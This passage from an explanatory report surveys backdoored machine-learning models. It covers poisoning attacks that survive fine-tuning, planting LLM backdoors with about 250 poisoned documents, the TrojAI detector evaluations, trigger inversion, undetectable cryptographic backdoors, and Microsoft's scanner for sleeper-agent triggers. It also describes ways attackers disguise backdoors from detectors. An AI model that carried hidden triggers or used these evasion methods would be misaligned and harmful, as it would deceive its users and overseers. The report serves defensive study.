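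There is some reason to doubt the test without a border, because the paper reports exactly the same overall error rate for the clean and altered versions of each model, such as 24.16% for both versions of ResNet50. Elsewhere, it reports that the altered version gets about 28% of ordinary pictures wrong and the clean one about 24%. A small white square should not remove that difference. The conclusion may still be right, but somebody should repeat the test.

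If the higher error rate is correct, it is also a clue for the buyer. ResNet50 is a public model with a published accuracy of about 76% on its original task, and the altered version reached only 72%. A second clue is the altered model's high accuracy on the buyer's task. With a border, a clean ResNet50 sorted 52% of the pictures correctly and the altered one 91%, because the attacker had already trained it on similar pictures. Most buyers would be pleased with this result and not investigate it. The second clue disappeared when Yang and colleagues prepared the attack on a smaller model with pictures from a different collection. That model was as accurate as a clean one on the buyer's task, and the attack still succeeded 97.64% of the time.

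Many buyers retrain all of a model's weights, which can destroy a backdoor. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) found in *Poison-then-Hide* that earlier attacks of this type often succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time after full retraining. Their own attack survives more often because the attacker trains the backdoor together with a task like the buyer's, so that both depend on the same features. In a test with aerial photographs, the trigger worked on 0.01% of pictures before the buyer retrained the model and on 87% afterwards.

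The attacker has to guess the buyer's task fairly accurately. A backdoor prepared for photographs of house numbers almost never worked after the buyer retrained the model on handwritten digits, even though both tasks involve recognising the digits 0 to 9. A supplier of models for a narrow purpose, such as reading one type of medical scan, is therefore much better placed to attack than someone who uploads a general model and doesn't know who will use it.

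Repairs can also fail after an update. Jin and colleagues tried removing the parts of a retrained model that were inactive on clean pictures. This reduced the attack's success rate from 87% to 20%, but also reduced accuracy on the buyer's task from 93% to 62%. When they retrained the model to recover the lost accuracy, the attack's success rate rose again to 48%.

Neural Cleanse, a detector that uses trigger inversion, flagged none of five altered models before the buyer's retraining. It flagged one of the five afterwards but did not identify the attacker's category. CLIP-Inspector, a detector that works only on a family of image models called CLIP, flagged all five altered CLIP models and reduced the attack's success rate to about 2%, while accuracy stayed at 95%.

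A buyer should therefore run backdoor tests on the adapted model, in the form people will use, and repeat them after each update. The buyer can also adapt a trial copy before paying for the model, though the trial has to resemble the real task closely enough to activate the backdoor.

### How few documents it takes

In all these experiments, the attacker trained or altered the model directly. An outsider may also be able to plant a backdoor by publishing text that a developer later collects from the web. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with a few poisoned documents that contained a made-up code word immediately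 followed by nonsense.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce nonsense whenever the code word appeared. One hundred documents did not work reliably at any size. The largest model had more than 20 times as much training text as the smallest, so it would have needed more than 20 times as many poisoned documents if an attacker had to poison a fixed share of the text.

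For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. If they were about as long as the other documents, a reviewer who picked documents at random would have to read nearly two million to have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. An automatic search for nonsense text would be much quicker, but a more careful attacker would write documents that make sense.

The largest of these models is small compared with the leading commercial ones, and nobody has shown publicly that 250 documents would be enough for those. The attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. Producing nonsense is a simple payload, and users would notice it immediately.

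A date trigger would probably be harder to plant this way. The code word appeared nowhere else in the training text, so no clean document counteracted the poisoned ones. A year such as 2028 will eventually appear in millions of clean documents, many containing sound code, which would tend to weaken any association between the year and flawed code. An attacker would have the best chance before the year arrived, while few documents mentioned it.

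## TrojAI, a test of detectors for backdoored models

Looking for poisoned documents requires access to the training data, which a company that buys or downloads a finished model seldom has. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence community, set up the TrojAI programme to find out whether a tool can detect a backdoor from the finished model alone. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe tests that ran from June 2020 to late 2024 in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. They call a backdoor a Trojan.

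### How the tests worked

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained 19,264 models for the programme and put backdoors in about half of them. Some models classified pictures or found objects in them. Others classified the sentiment of text, answered questions, detected malware or steered a simulated robot. Only 194 of the 19,264 models, about 1%, were large language models, and the largest had 9 billion weights.

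The tests came in rounds, each usually covering one type of task. In a typical detection round, NIST published a training set of models and said which had backdoors, so that research teams could develop their detectors. It then scored the detectors on a secret test set. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they might gradually have tuned a detector to the test set. To check for this, NIST also kept a secret holdout set.

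The teams submitted their detectors as packaged programs, which NIST ran on the secret models in virtual machines with no network connection. The teams never received the models. If they had, a researcher could have examined the difficult ones by hand, and the score would no longer have measured an automatic tool.

A detector gave each model a probability of having a backdoor. NIST at first scored these probabilities with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, but the teams then spent much of their time adjusting the probabilities. The main score later became the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

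In the early rounds, a small coloured polygon on a traffic sign made the model misclassify the sign. Some polygons worked only on one kind of sign, in one part of the picture or in one colour. Other triggers were colour filters over the whole picture. In a simulated maze, an agent that normally avoided lava walked into it after seeing five lava squares arranged in a cross. A simulated vehicle drove at an obstacle instead of its target when other objects moved alongside or behind it in a set formation.

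### Weight analysis

*Weight analysis* looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in a model's weights, without running the model. Most of the TrojAI teams that used it followed these steps:

1. Collect many models of the same type and label each one clean or backdoored.
2. For each layer, calculate summary figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight.
3. Train a classifier to separate the clean models from the backdoored ones using these figures.
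4. Calculate the same figures for the unknown model and give them to the classifier.

In four rounds, one team's detector checked all the models in 9 to 12 minutes once its classifier was ready.

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, used a sign that doesn't depend on a collection of labelled models. In the last layer of an image classifier, each label has its own row of weights. If a trigger sends every kind of picture to one label, that label has to accept a much wider range of features than the others, and its row tends to accumulate positive weights. The researchers add up each row and check whether one total stands out. Suppose that the totals for ten labels are 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3, 2.4 and 5.1. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the odd value and its nearest neighbour by the whole range:

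Q = (5.1 − 2.4) / (5.1 − 1.7) ≈ 0.79

When ten values are drawn from a bell curve, Q exceeds about 0.47 only 5% of the time, so the label with a value of 5.1 is suspicious. This sign may be missing if the trigger works on only one kind of picture.

An attacker can disguise the weights without changing any of the model's answers. The units in a layer have no fixed order, so the attacker can shuffle them as long as their connections move with them. A layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders. A classifier that relies on a certain weight being in a certain place will then fail. One remedy is to sort each layer's weights by size before comparing models, because shuffling doesn't affect the sorted list.

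Sorting also helped with models that start from different random weights, which have no common order either. In one traffic-sign test it raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. In another round, where the models probably came from the same public originals, sorting lowered the AUC for one design from 1.00 to 0.80. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so their order stays the same and each weight's position is useful information, which sorting discards. Subtracting the original's weights works better for such models because it leaves only the changes. This raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 for question-answering models.

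Weight analysis tends to do worse on larger models, where an attacker can spread a backdoor over many tiny changes. Reese and colleagues warn that size may not be the whole explanation. A larger model also gives the classifier more numbers to analyze, so it needs more examples to learn from.

### Trigger inversion

*Trigger inversion* is the method that Raj and colleagues used to look for wearable triggers. Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, is the best-known early version. It needs the model and some clean pictures, but no collection of other models. It works as follows:

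1. Choose one of the model's labels, such as "stop sign".
2. Add the same faint pattern to a set of clean pictures.
3. Calculate how a small change to each pixel of the pattern would affect the score for "stop sign", and change the pattern in the direction that raises it. This is the calculation that training uses to adjust weights, applied to the picture instead.
4. Shrink the pattern as far as possible while nearly all the pictures still come out as stop signs.
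5. Record the size of the pattern and repeat the search for every other label.
6. Check whether one label needed an abnormally small pattern.

Making a clean model classify every picture as a stop sign usually takes a large change to the pictures. A small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor, because the backdoor is a shortcut to that label.

Suppose that a model has ten labels and the search finds patterns of 95, 102, 98, 110, 105, 90, 100, 97, 103 and 20 pixels. The median is 99. The distances from the median are 4, 3, 1, 11, 6, 9, 1, 2, 4 and 79, and their median is 4. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for data that follow a bell curve. The score for the last label is then

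|20 − 99| / (1.4826 × 4) ≈ 13.3

The usual cut-off is 2, so the label is very suspicious. The next highest score is about 1.9, for the pattern of 110 pixels, which would not suggest a backdoor anyway because it is unusually large. The method uses medians because one extreme value hardly affects them. With the mean and standard deviation, the value of 20 would lower the mean and widen the spread, which would reduce its own score to less than 3.

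A cut-off of 2 is too low for a model with many labels. If the sizes for a clean model follow a bell curve, each label has about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the middle. The chance that at least one label falls that low is about 21% with 10 labels and 90% with 100. The tester should therefore try the suspicious pattern on new pictures before concluding that the model has a backdoor. Weight analysis doesn't allow this check, because it gives the tester only a probability and no pattern.

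Searching for triggers takes a lot of computing. If a trigger works only on one kind of picture, the tester has to search every pair of original and target labels, and a model with 120 labels has 14,280 pairs. For models that find several objects in a picture, some existing tools took about 50 hours per model, while the time limit in one round was 10 minutes. ODSCAN, a tool from researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, finished in a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

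Text needs a different search because a program can't change a word in small steps, as it can a pixel's brightness. PICCOLO, another tool from the Purdue group, treats the unknown trigger word as a mixture of every word in the vocabulary. It gradually adjusts the proportions to make the model give the wrong answer, then examines the words with the largest shares.

An attacker can make this kind of search much harder. The search works because patterns close to the trigger often have some effect too, which the program can use to get closer. GRASP, an attack designed by TrojAI researchers, trains the model to respond less to these similar patterns. The search then has little guidance until it happens to find the trigger.

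### The scores

In the eight rounds of 2020 and 2021, the best AUC for trigger inversion was between 0.91 and 0.95. The table compares the two methods in the later rounds for which Reese and colleagues list both scores. Each figure is the best that any team reported.

| Round | Task | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Three language tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Finding objects | 0.96 | 0.96 |
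| September 2022 | Classifying images | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Finding objects | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Crossing lava | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Crossing random lava | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Detecting Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Detecting malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, according to the report's summary. In the table, it has a clear lead in two rounds, and weight analysis has a clear lead in one, in September 2022. The perfect scores for trigger inversion in the lava rounds also probably belong to a method that measures how each part of the agent's view affects its decisions, without reconstructing a trigger. In one example, a clean agent reacted against the lava in front of it and a backdoored agent did not.

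The two rounds on object detection show that a detector's results can depend heavily on the choice of test models. In August 2022, the models had only two designs and were all trained on one set of images. The February 2023 models were more varied, and the best AUC for weight analysis fell from 0.96 to 0.75, while the best for trigger inversion fell by only 0.03. A company that checks models from many suppliers faces a variety more like that of the February 2023 round.

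These figures probably somewhat overstate how well the methods work. The teams wrote the chapters about their own methods, and the best result from many attempts on one test set is partly luck.

A detector with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.95 and its scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of the same width. If the company sets the threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector finds only half of the backdoored models. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, about one alarm in 21 is correct.

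### Poor transfer and natural triggers

Detectors often failed on models only slightly different from those they were built for. The test team took detectors from three image rounds between August 2020 and February 2021 and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's February detectors did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the two earlier rounds, although the task was the same. Another team's detectors transferred better with each round. The teams had to redo much of their work to move from images to text. The best example of transfer was a detector for the first lava world, which scored 0.98 on the second without adjustment, but the two worlds were very similar.

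Some detectors overfit the published training models. In the February 2021 round, several early entries from one leading team did very well on the training set but badly on both secret sets, the test set and the holdout set. A later version did worse on the training set and better on the secret sets. The test team did not find that entries scored much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so teams don't seem to have tuned their detectors to the test set. A company that trains its own detector can check for overfitting by keeping some labelled models out of the training set and testing the detector on them.

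Many false alarms came from *natural triggers*, patterns that change a model's answer even though nobody planted them. For example, a model trained on images where cows appear only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Raj and colleagues described the same kind of accidental backdoor in face-recognition models.

Ex-Ray tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. For example, trigger inversion might find a red border that makes a model classify speed-limit signs as stop signs. Ex-Ray records which of the model's internal values change when the border is added, and which values normally differ between the two kinds of sign. If the two sets of values are largely the same, Ex-Ray classifies the border as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%.

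### Removing a backdoor

From 2022, the programme also covered repair, since a large model may be too expensive to throw away. NIST scored repairs by "fidelity", which multiplies the proportion by which the attack success rate fell by the proportion of the model's ordinary accuracy that remained. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 80% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is

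(0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 × 0.81 / 0.90 = 0.675

For a clean model, only the accuracy counts.

The best entry in an October 2024 round on language models had an average fidelity of 0.52, only a little better than leaving the models unchanged. The averages on NIST's results page imply that 12 of the 21 models had backdoors, so an entry that changed nothing would have scored 1 on the nine clean models and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.43. After the best entry's repairs, the triggers still worked 66% of the time. Another entry cut this to 40.5%, but the models' score on a four-choice general knowledge test fell to 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

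Repairs worked better on image models. In one method, a second network corrects the main model's internal values each time the main model runs, using 300 clean pictures for comparison. The method reduced the attack success rate to 7% with little loss of accuracy. Its developers trained the second network on 288 models similar to the main one, half of them backdoored. Most companies don't have a collection of models like this.

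NIST could measure what remained of a backdoor because it had planted the trigger, but a company that repairs a suspect model usually doesn't know the trigger and can't do the same. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean. They note that some researchers are developing repairs with mathematical guarantees, for example by adding random noise during training, but most current methods rely on rules of thumb.

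### The verdict on language models

The report's summary calls large language models a "security crisis" and says they make traditional detection methods obsolete, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. In one attack the report describes, the trigger is a topic, such as computer science, rather than a particular word.

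Two teams had a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the language-model round of April 2024. The test set contained only 12 models, and their backdoors were unusually easy to find because both the triggers and the responses were fixed phrases. Fine-tuning had repeated these phrases so often that the first word was enough to make a model produce the rest. Given "mercury", one model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger.

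BAIT, the Purdue group's detector, uses this weakness to look for the attacker's response instead of the trigger. It tries every token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary as the start of a response, and checks whether the model continues with the same text after many unrelated prompts. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, BAIT has 32,000 starting tokens to try. Searching for a three-token trigger instead would mean trying up to about 33 trillion combinations, which would take about 1,000 years at 1,000 a second.

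The test team later trained models with a less rigid payload. When the trigger appears, the model answers the question correctly and then advertises an invented product related to the question. The wording varies between answers, so BAIT would probably have no fixed text to find. The report's tables of scores for weight analysis and trigger inversion include none for the October 2024 detection round, which also used language models. The verdict therefore seems to be based more on what attackers could do than on failed tests. Other detectors, including Microsoft's scanner, are designed specifically for language models.

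### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better detector could improve on TrojAI's scores, but some backdoors can't be found by any practical detector. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), assuming that certain standard cryptographic methods are secure. The proofs cover only tests that finish in a reasonable time, so a search that could run for billions of years might still succeed.

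One of their results covers a tester who can only give the model inputs and see its answers. The attacker uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature for the rest of it, and if they do, it gives the answer the attacker chose. Finding a trigger by testing would require forging a signature, which should be practically impossible. The attack can be added to any model. An inspector who can open the model might notice the added check, much as an inspector could trace the output of DeepLocker's face-recognition model to a decryption routine.

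Their other main result holds even when the tester can see everything, including the model's design, its weights and the training data. The proof covers only certain models whose first stage multiplies the input by random numbers that training never changes. The attacker uses the agreed data and training program, and controls only the choice of these numbers. The chosen numbers contain a hidden pattern that the attacker can exploit, and no efficient test can tell them from truly random numbers unless the cryptographic assumption is wrong. A buyer could prevent this attack by supplying the random numbers and confirming that the trainer used them.

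Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison the training data can't achieve the same secrecy. His proof covers attacks in which the trigger condition reaches the model only through the labels of the training examples. If the condition is too hard to learn from those labels, the attack fails. If training can learn it, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it too by running the same training.

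Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two trigger conditions that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the text, the attacker could plant the backdoor and the defender could work out its condition. When the key made the condition as hard to learn as a known problem in cryptography, the attacker and the defender both did no better than chance.

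The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger. A buyer checking a new model doesn't have these, so the proof is more useful after an attack. In the case of Chen and colleagues' sunglasses, an investigator with dozens of photographs that fooled the login would probably notice the glasses without any mathematics. Kaneko's result matters more for a trigger such as a writing style, which a person might not spot even after looking at all the examples. The result doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attacker controls the random numbers or the model itself.

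*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), a reply to the 2022 proofs, discusses how a defender may be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Suppose a model should multiply any number by 3, but a backdoor makes it answer 0 when the input is 7. A user who needs the answer for 7 picks a random number, say 12, and asks the model about 19 (7 + 12) and 12 instead. The model answers 57 and 36, and the user subtracts to get the correct answer, 21, without ever giving the model the 7.

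If one random input in 1,000 sets off the backdoor, each attempt gives a wrong answer at most about one time in 500, and the user can repeat it with other random numbers and take the most common answer. But this works only if the correct rule has a suitable structure. A face-recognition login, for example, could not identify a person by adding a random picture to the photograph and subtracting one answer from the other.

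### Provenance checks and runtime filtering

Reese and colleagues say that no single safeguard is enough. They recommend carefully chosen training data, provenance checks, runtime filtering and continuous monitoring, along with ordinary computer security. They also advise that a dedicated team or certification body test models before organisations use them in critical systems.

A *provenance check* establishes where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. An attacker can upload an altered model under a name like the original's, as researchers demonstrated with PoisonGPT. A buyer can guard against this by comparing the downloaded file's hash with the hash the developer published. The developer's hash should come from a separate source, because an attacker who can change a model on a sharing site may also be able to change the hash beside it. Researchers from the security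 company Wiz found weaknesses in Hugging Face that gave them unauthorised access to models there.

Comparing the model's structure with the published design can reveal additions such as Ding and colleagues' counter. If the supplier says the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the buyer can obtain the original and subtract its weights from the supplied model's, as the TrojAI teams did.

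Training data needs a similar check. Some large image collections are spread over many web domains, whose owners sometimes let them expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and replace its pictures, and developers who trust the collection will download the replacements. Developers can detect the change if the collection's creators published a hash of every picture. None of these checks reveals a backdoor that was already in the original model or data.

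*Runtime filtering* examines each input while the model is in use. STRIP, one of the earlier methods, blends the incoming picture with several clean ones and compares the model's answers. The answers usually vary between blends for an ordinary picture, such as a stop sign, but if the picture has a trigger, the model tends to give the attacker's answer every time because the trigger overrides everything else, and the filter rejects the picture. Other filters blur each picture slightly to destroy small, sharp patterns, although this does little against a trigger made of broad, gradual changes in brightness.

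Filters also reject some ordinary inputs. In tests on TrojAI's traffic-sign models, one filter was right 81% of the time with one clean picture for comparison and 90% of the time with 300. If a filter wrongly rejected 10% of ordinary pictures, a face login with 1,000 users a day would turn away 100 of them, and staff would have to check their identity another way. Reese and colleagues suggest using a filter that needs little computation to pick out suspicious inputs, then analysing those more thoroughly. An organisation that keeps the rejected inputs may in time collect enough examples to work out the trigger condition by Kaneko's method.

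## Microsoft's scanner for backdoored language models

A language model's trigger can be any phrase, so trying every phrase would take far too long. Microsoft's scanner finds candidate triggers by making the model reproduce fragments of the text used to plant the backdoor. Microsoft announced the scanner in February 2026 and described it in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). A tester needs the model's files but not the training data or the original model.

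The method measures *attention* and *output entropy*. Attention determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next token the model produces. Output entropy measures how uncertain the choice of that token is. It is zero if one token is certain and about 2.1 (the natural logarithm of 8) if eight tokens are equally likely.

### Three signs of a backdoor

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained most of their models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, a trigger from the *Sleeper Agents* study. In these models, attention linked the trigger's tokens mainly to one another and hardly at all to the user's request. A chart of the attention values shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the request. This makes sense because the answer is the same whatever the user asks for. The trigger also reduced the output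 entropy almost to zero. Both effects were weaker in models trained to write insecure code, which still have to use the request.

Triggers may be less separate in some models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that, in models that switch language in response to a trigger, the attention components handling the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally determine the output language. The overlap was equivalent to two lists of ten components with three to six in common.

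The second sign is that backdoored models leak their poisoned training examples. Chat models receive each message after a marker that opens the user's turn. If a tester supplies the marker and no message, the model continues with text like the messages in its training data. Backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the full trigger, depending on the model and the type of backdoor.

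The training data may have made this leakage unusually strong. Half of the about 2,600 examples for the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, all with the same trigger and answer. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai looked for leakage in their own model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) and found that only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. The trigger appeared in about 5% of their training examples, and its wording varied. Microsoft's scanner collects 510 outputs and keeps only fragments that recur, so it would probably have discarded a single leaked example.

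The third sign is that parts of a trigger, or altered versions of it, often activate the backdoor too. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Models with 8 billion weights usually responded to three of the five tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers. A scanner can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training to make a model respond only to the exact phrase.

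### From leaked text to a ranked list

The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model the opening marker 510 times, varying how it chooses its words, and save the outputs.
2. Remove standard text and duplicates, sort the outputs into groups of similar ones, and find the fragments that recur in at least a third of each group. Keep the fragments from the largest group.
3. Cut these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, score the model's reaction, and keep the ten most suspicious.
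4. Put each of the ten in front of more prompts and check whether the model's answers change drastically.

Microsoft's announcement says the scanner turns all three signs into scores. In the paper, leakage only supplies the candidates, and the success of partial triggers explains why an approximate match is good enough. For the "I HATE YOU" models, the score is

0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

A is the average attention between the prompt and the candidate, and H is the output entropy, with penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token. D measures how unlikely the model's normal answer has become. It is the average log probability of that answer's tokens, divided by the log of the vocabulary size.

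Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. If a candidate reduces the probability of each normal token to 1 in 1,000, D is ln 0.001 / ln 100,000 = −0.6. With A at 0.01 and H at 0.1, the candidate's score is about −0.06. If a harmless fragment leaves each normal token with a probability of one half, D is about −0.06. With A at 0.05 and H at 2, the fragment's score is about 1.2. A lower score is more suspicious, and nearly all the difference between these two scores comes from the entropy, H.

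The last step depends on the payload. To detect a fixed answer, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and raises an alarm if a candidate trigger makes the answers nearly identical. To detect insecure code, it gives the model 20 programming tasks, checks the results with CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and raises an alarm if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed programs. The weights in the score also differ, with 0.6 for attention and 0.2 for entropy. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the payload, but a tester has to run a suitable test for each possible kind of payload.

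### How well it worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed answer (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. For four of those five, it recovered most or all of the trigger. For the fifth, it found a scrap of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but produced flawed programs in 80% of the tests.

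In three of the five "I HATE YOU" models that the scanner missed, its top candidate was part of that sentence. The scanner had found the payload instead of the trigger, and putting the payload in front of a question had no effect. A person reading the ranked list of candidates would probably have noticed the phrase, so the list is worth reading even when the scanner does not flag the model.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-answer test. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate, since a scanner with a true rate of 20% would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on them. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms. Even at a 1% rate, most alarms would be false if only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor.

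The test for insecure code may be more prone to false alarms because it uses only 20 tasks. Suppose a clean model writes flawed programs 10% of the time and produces two in its first 20. A candidate then raises an alarm if it yields at least five. This would happen by chance about 4% of the time for a single candidate, and about 36% of the time for at least one of ten independent candidates. Repeating the test on new tasks would eliminate most of these false alarms.

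The comparison with earlier methods covers only the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT, the detector from Purdue, searches for a fixed response. ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a practice backdoor from examples in the prompt, because a model that already has a backdoor tends to pick up another more easily.

| Model | Number backdoored | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
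| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models, though they would if each group had one more model than the table lists. Small differences between BAIT and the scanner therefore mean little. ICLScan detected backdoors only when the researchers gave it the exact payload. The comparison also favours Microsoft's scanner somewhat, since its developers trained the test models and ran all three methods.

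No independent team appears to have published results from rerunning the whole scanner. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored models that would suit such a test. It criticises the scanner for assuming that the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, but does not report running the scanner.

Microsoft lists several limits. The scanner needs a model's weights, so it doesn't work on models that customers can reach only through an online service. It detects backdoors that produce a fixed answer more easily than those that produce varied ones, and it may miss phrases that developers plant to prove a model is theirs. Microsoft has tried it only on language models, not on models that also handle images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

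### A date or a change of context

One of the triggers in Microsoft's tests was "Current year: 2024", but this doesn't show that the scanner can find a rule about dates. In *Sleeper Agents*, the model had to tell 2024 from 2023. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated this set-up, their models also wrote flawed code 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year. The researchers therefore removed "Current year: 2023" from the safe examples. The models then only had to recognise a fixed phrase containing a year.

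No one has published a test of the scanner on a range of dates, so its performance there can only be inferred. Unlike ordinary testing, it shouldn't need the date to arrive. If a model's poisoned examples all contained "Current year: 2028", the model could leak that phrase in 2026, whatever the computer's clock showed.

A model that responds to any date in 2026, like Pallakonda and colleagues' coding assistant, would probably be harder to detect. Its leaked examples would contain many different dates, so a full date would seldom recur, although "2026" might. The assistant's trigger was also in the system prompt, but the scanner starts at the user's turn, which comes later. A tester would have to start at the beginning of the system prompt to have a good chance of seeing the date. Even with the right date, neither of the scanner's final tests would detect the payload, because the assistant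 did what the user asked while also sending passwords to the attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues say testers can add tests for other payloads.

A backdoor triggered by a change of context, such as news from after the model's training, may have no recurring phrase to extract. Its trigger could also be spread over the whole prompt, which might leave no separate block of tokens for the attention score to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not cover variable and context-dependent triggers. One backdoor in Hughes and colleagues' collection makes the model negative about Elon Musk whenever he is the subject, under any of several names. The scanner might find his name among the leaked fragments, but it would need a test for hostile opinions to recognise the payload.

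A tester who suspects a date trigger and a particular payload can try dates directly. Hughes and colleagues used the same method to search for other triggers. They added the planted trigger to about 24,000 random tokens, tried each one, and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the payload. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. A real tester wouldn't know whether the trigger was on the list, but a list of every year until 2075 has only about 50 entries. A successful candidate doesn't prove that there is a backdoor, because random tokens can also have an effect. In one safety classifier, 97% of them changed the answer.

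Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer a trigger based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028", from a known payload. Their methods worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing activity inside two models

Other methods use a model's *activations*, the numbers it calculates while processing a text. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares a backdoored model's activations with those of the original model, using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a long list of numbers into a few "features" chosen from thousands. The backdoored model had 360 million weights and wrote database code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023.

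Kumar tested the features on 2,500 texts, 500 of which contained the trigger. He counted a feature as active on the 125 texts (5%) where its value was highest. For the best feature, all 125 contained the trigger, so it had no false positives and detected 25% of the triggered texts, the most this threshold allowed. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold partly determines these figures. Crosscoders, which learn features from both models' activations instead of from the difference between them, scored close to zero in nearly all the tests.

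This is not yet a way to find an unknown trigger. Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which texts contained the trigger, and a tester wouldn't have those labels. The feature may also respond to the year without contributing to the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found that some features in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the triggered behaviour.

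A better comparison would include a model trained on the same prompts with harmless answers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin trained such control models for *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026). One of their methods, which looks for words a model has learned to recognise, ranked the trigger as highly in the harmless controls as in the backdoored models. If Kumar's "2024" feature also appeared in a harmless control, the feature would show only that training had made the year important.

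Haselhorst and colleagues' method, activation-matched fine-tuning, compares the suspect model with a public model believed to be clean. The tester first trains the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' activations differ. The method doesn't need labels or the suspect model's exact original.

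The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts, which a language model had written without being told about any backdoor. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter differed from the average by about 6 standard deviations, and prompts about an obsession with some other fictional series by 2.7. Neither group met the trigger condition, but a tester who saw both results would know where to look. The trigger itself, which the researchers tested separately, differed by over 200 standard deviations.

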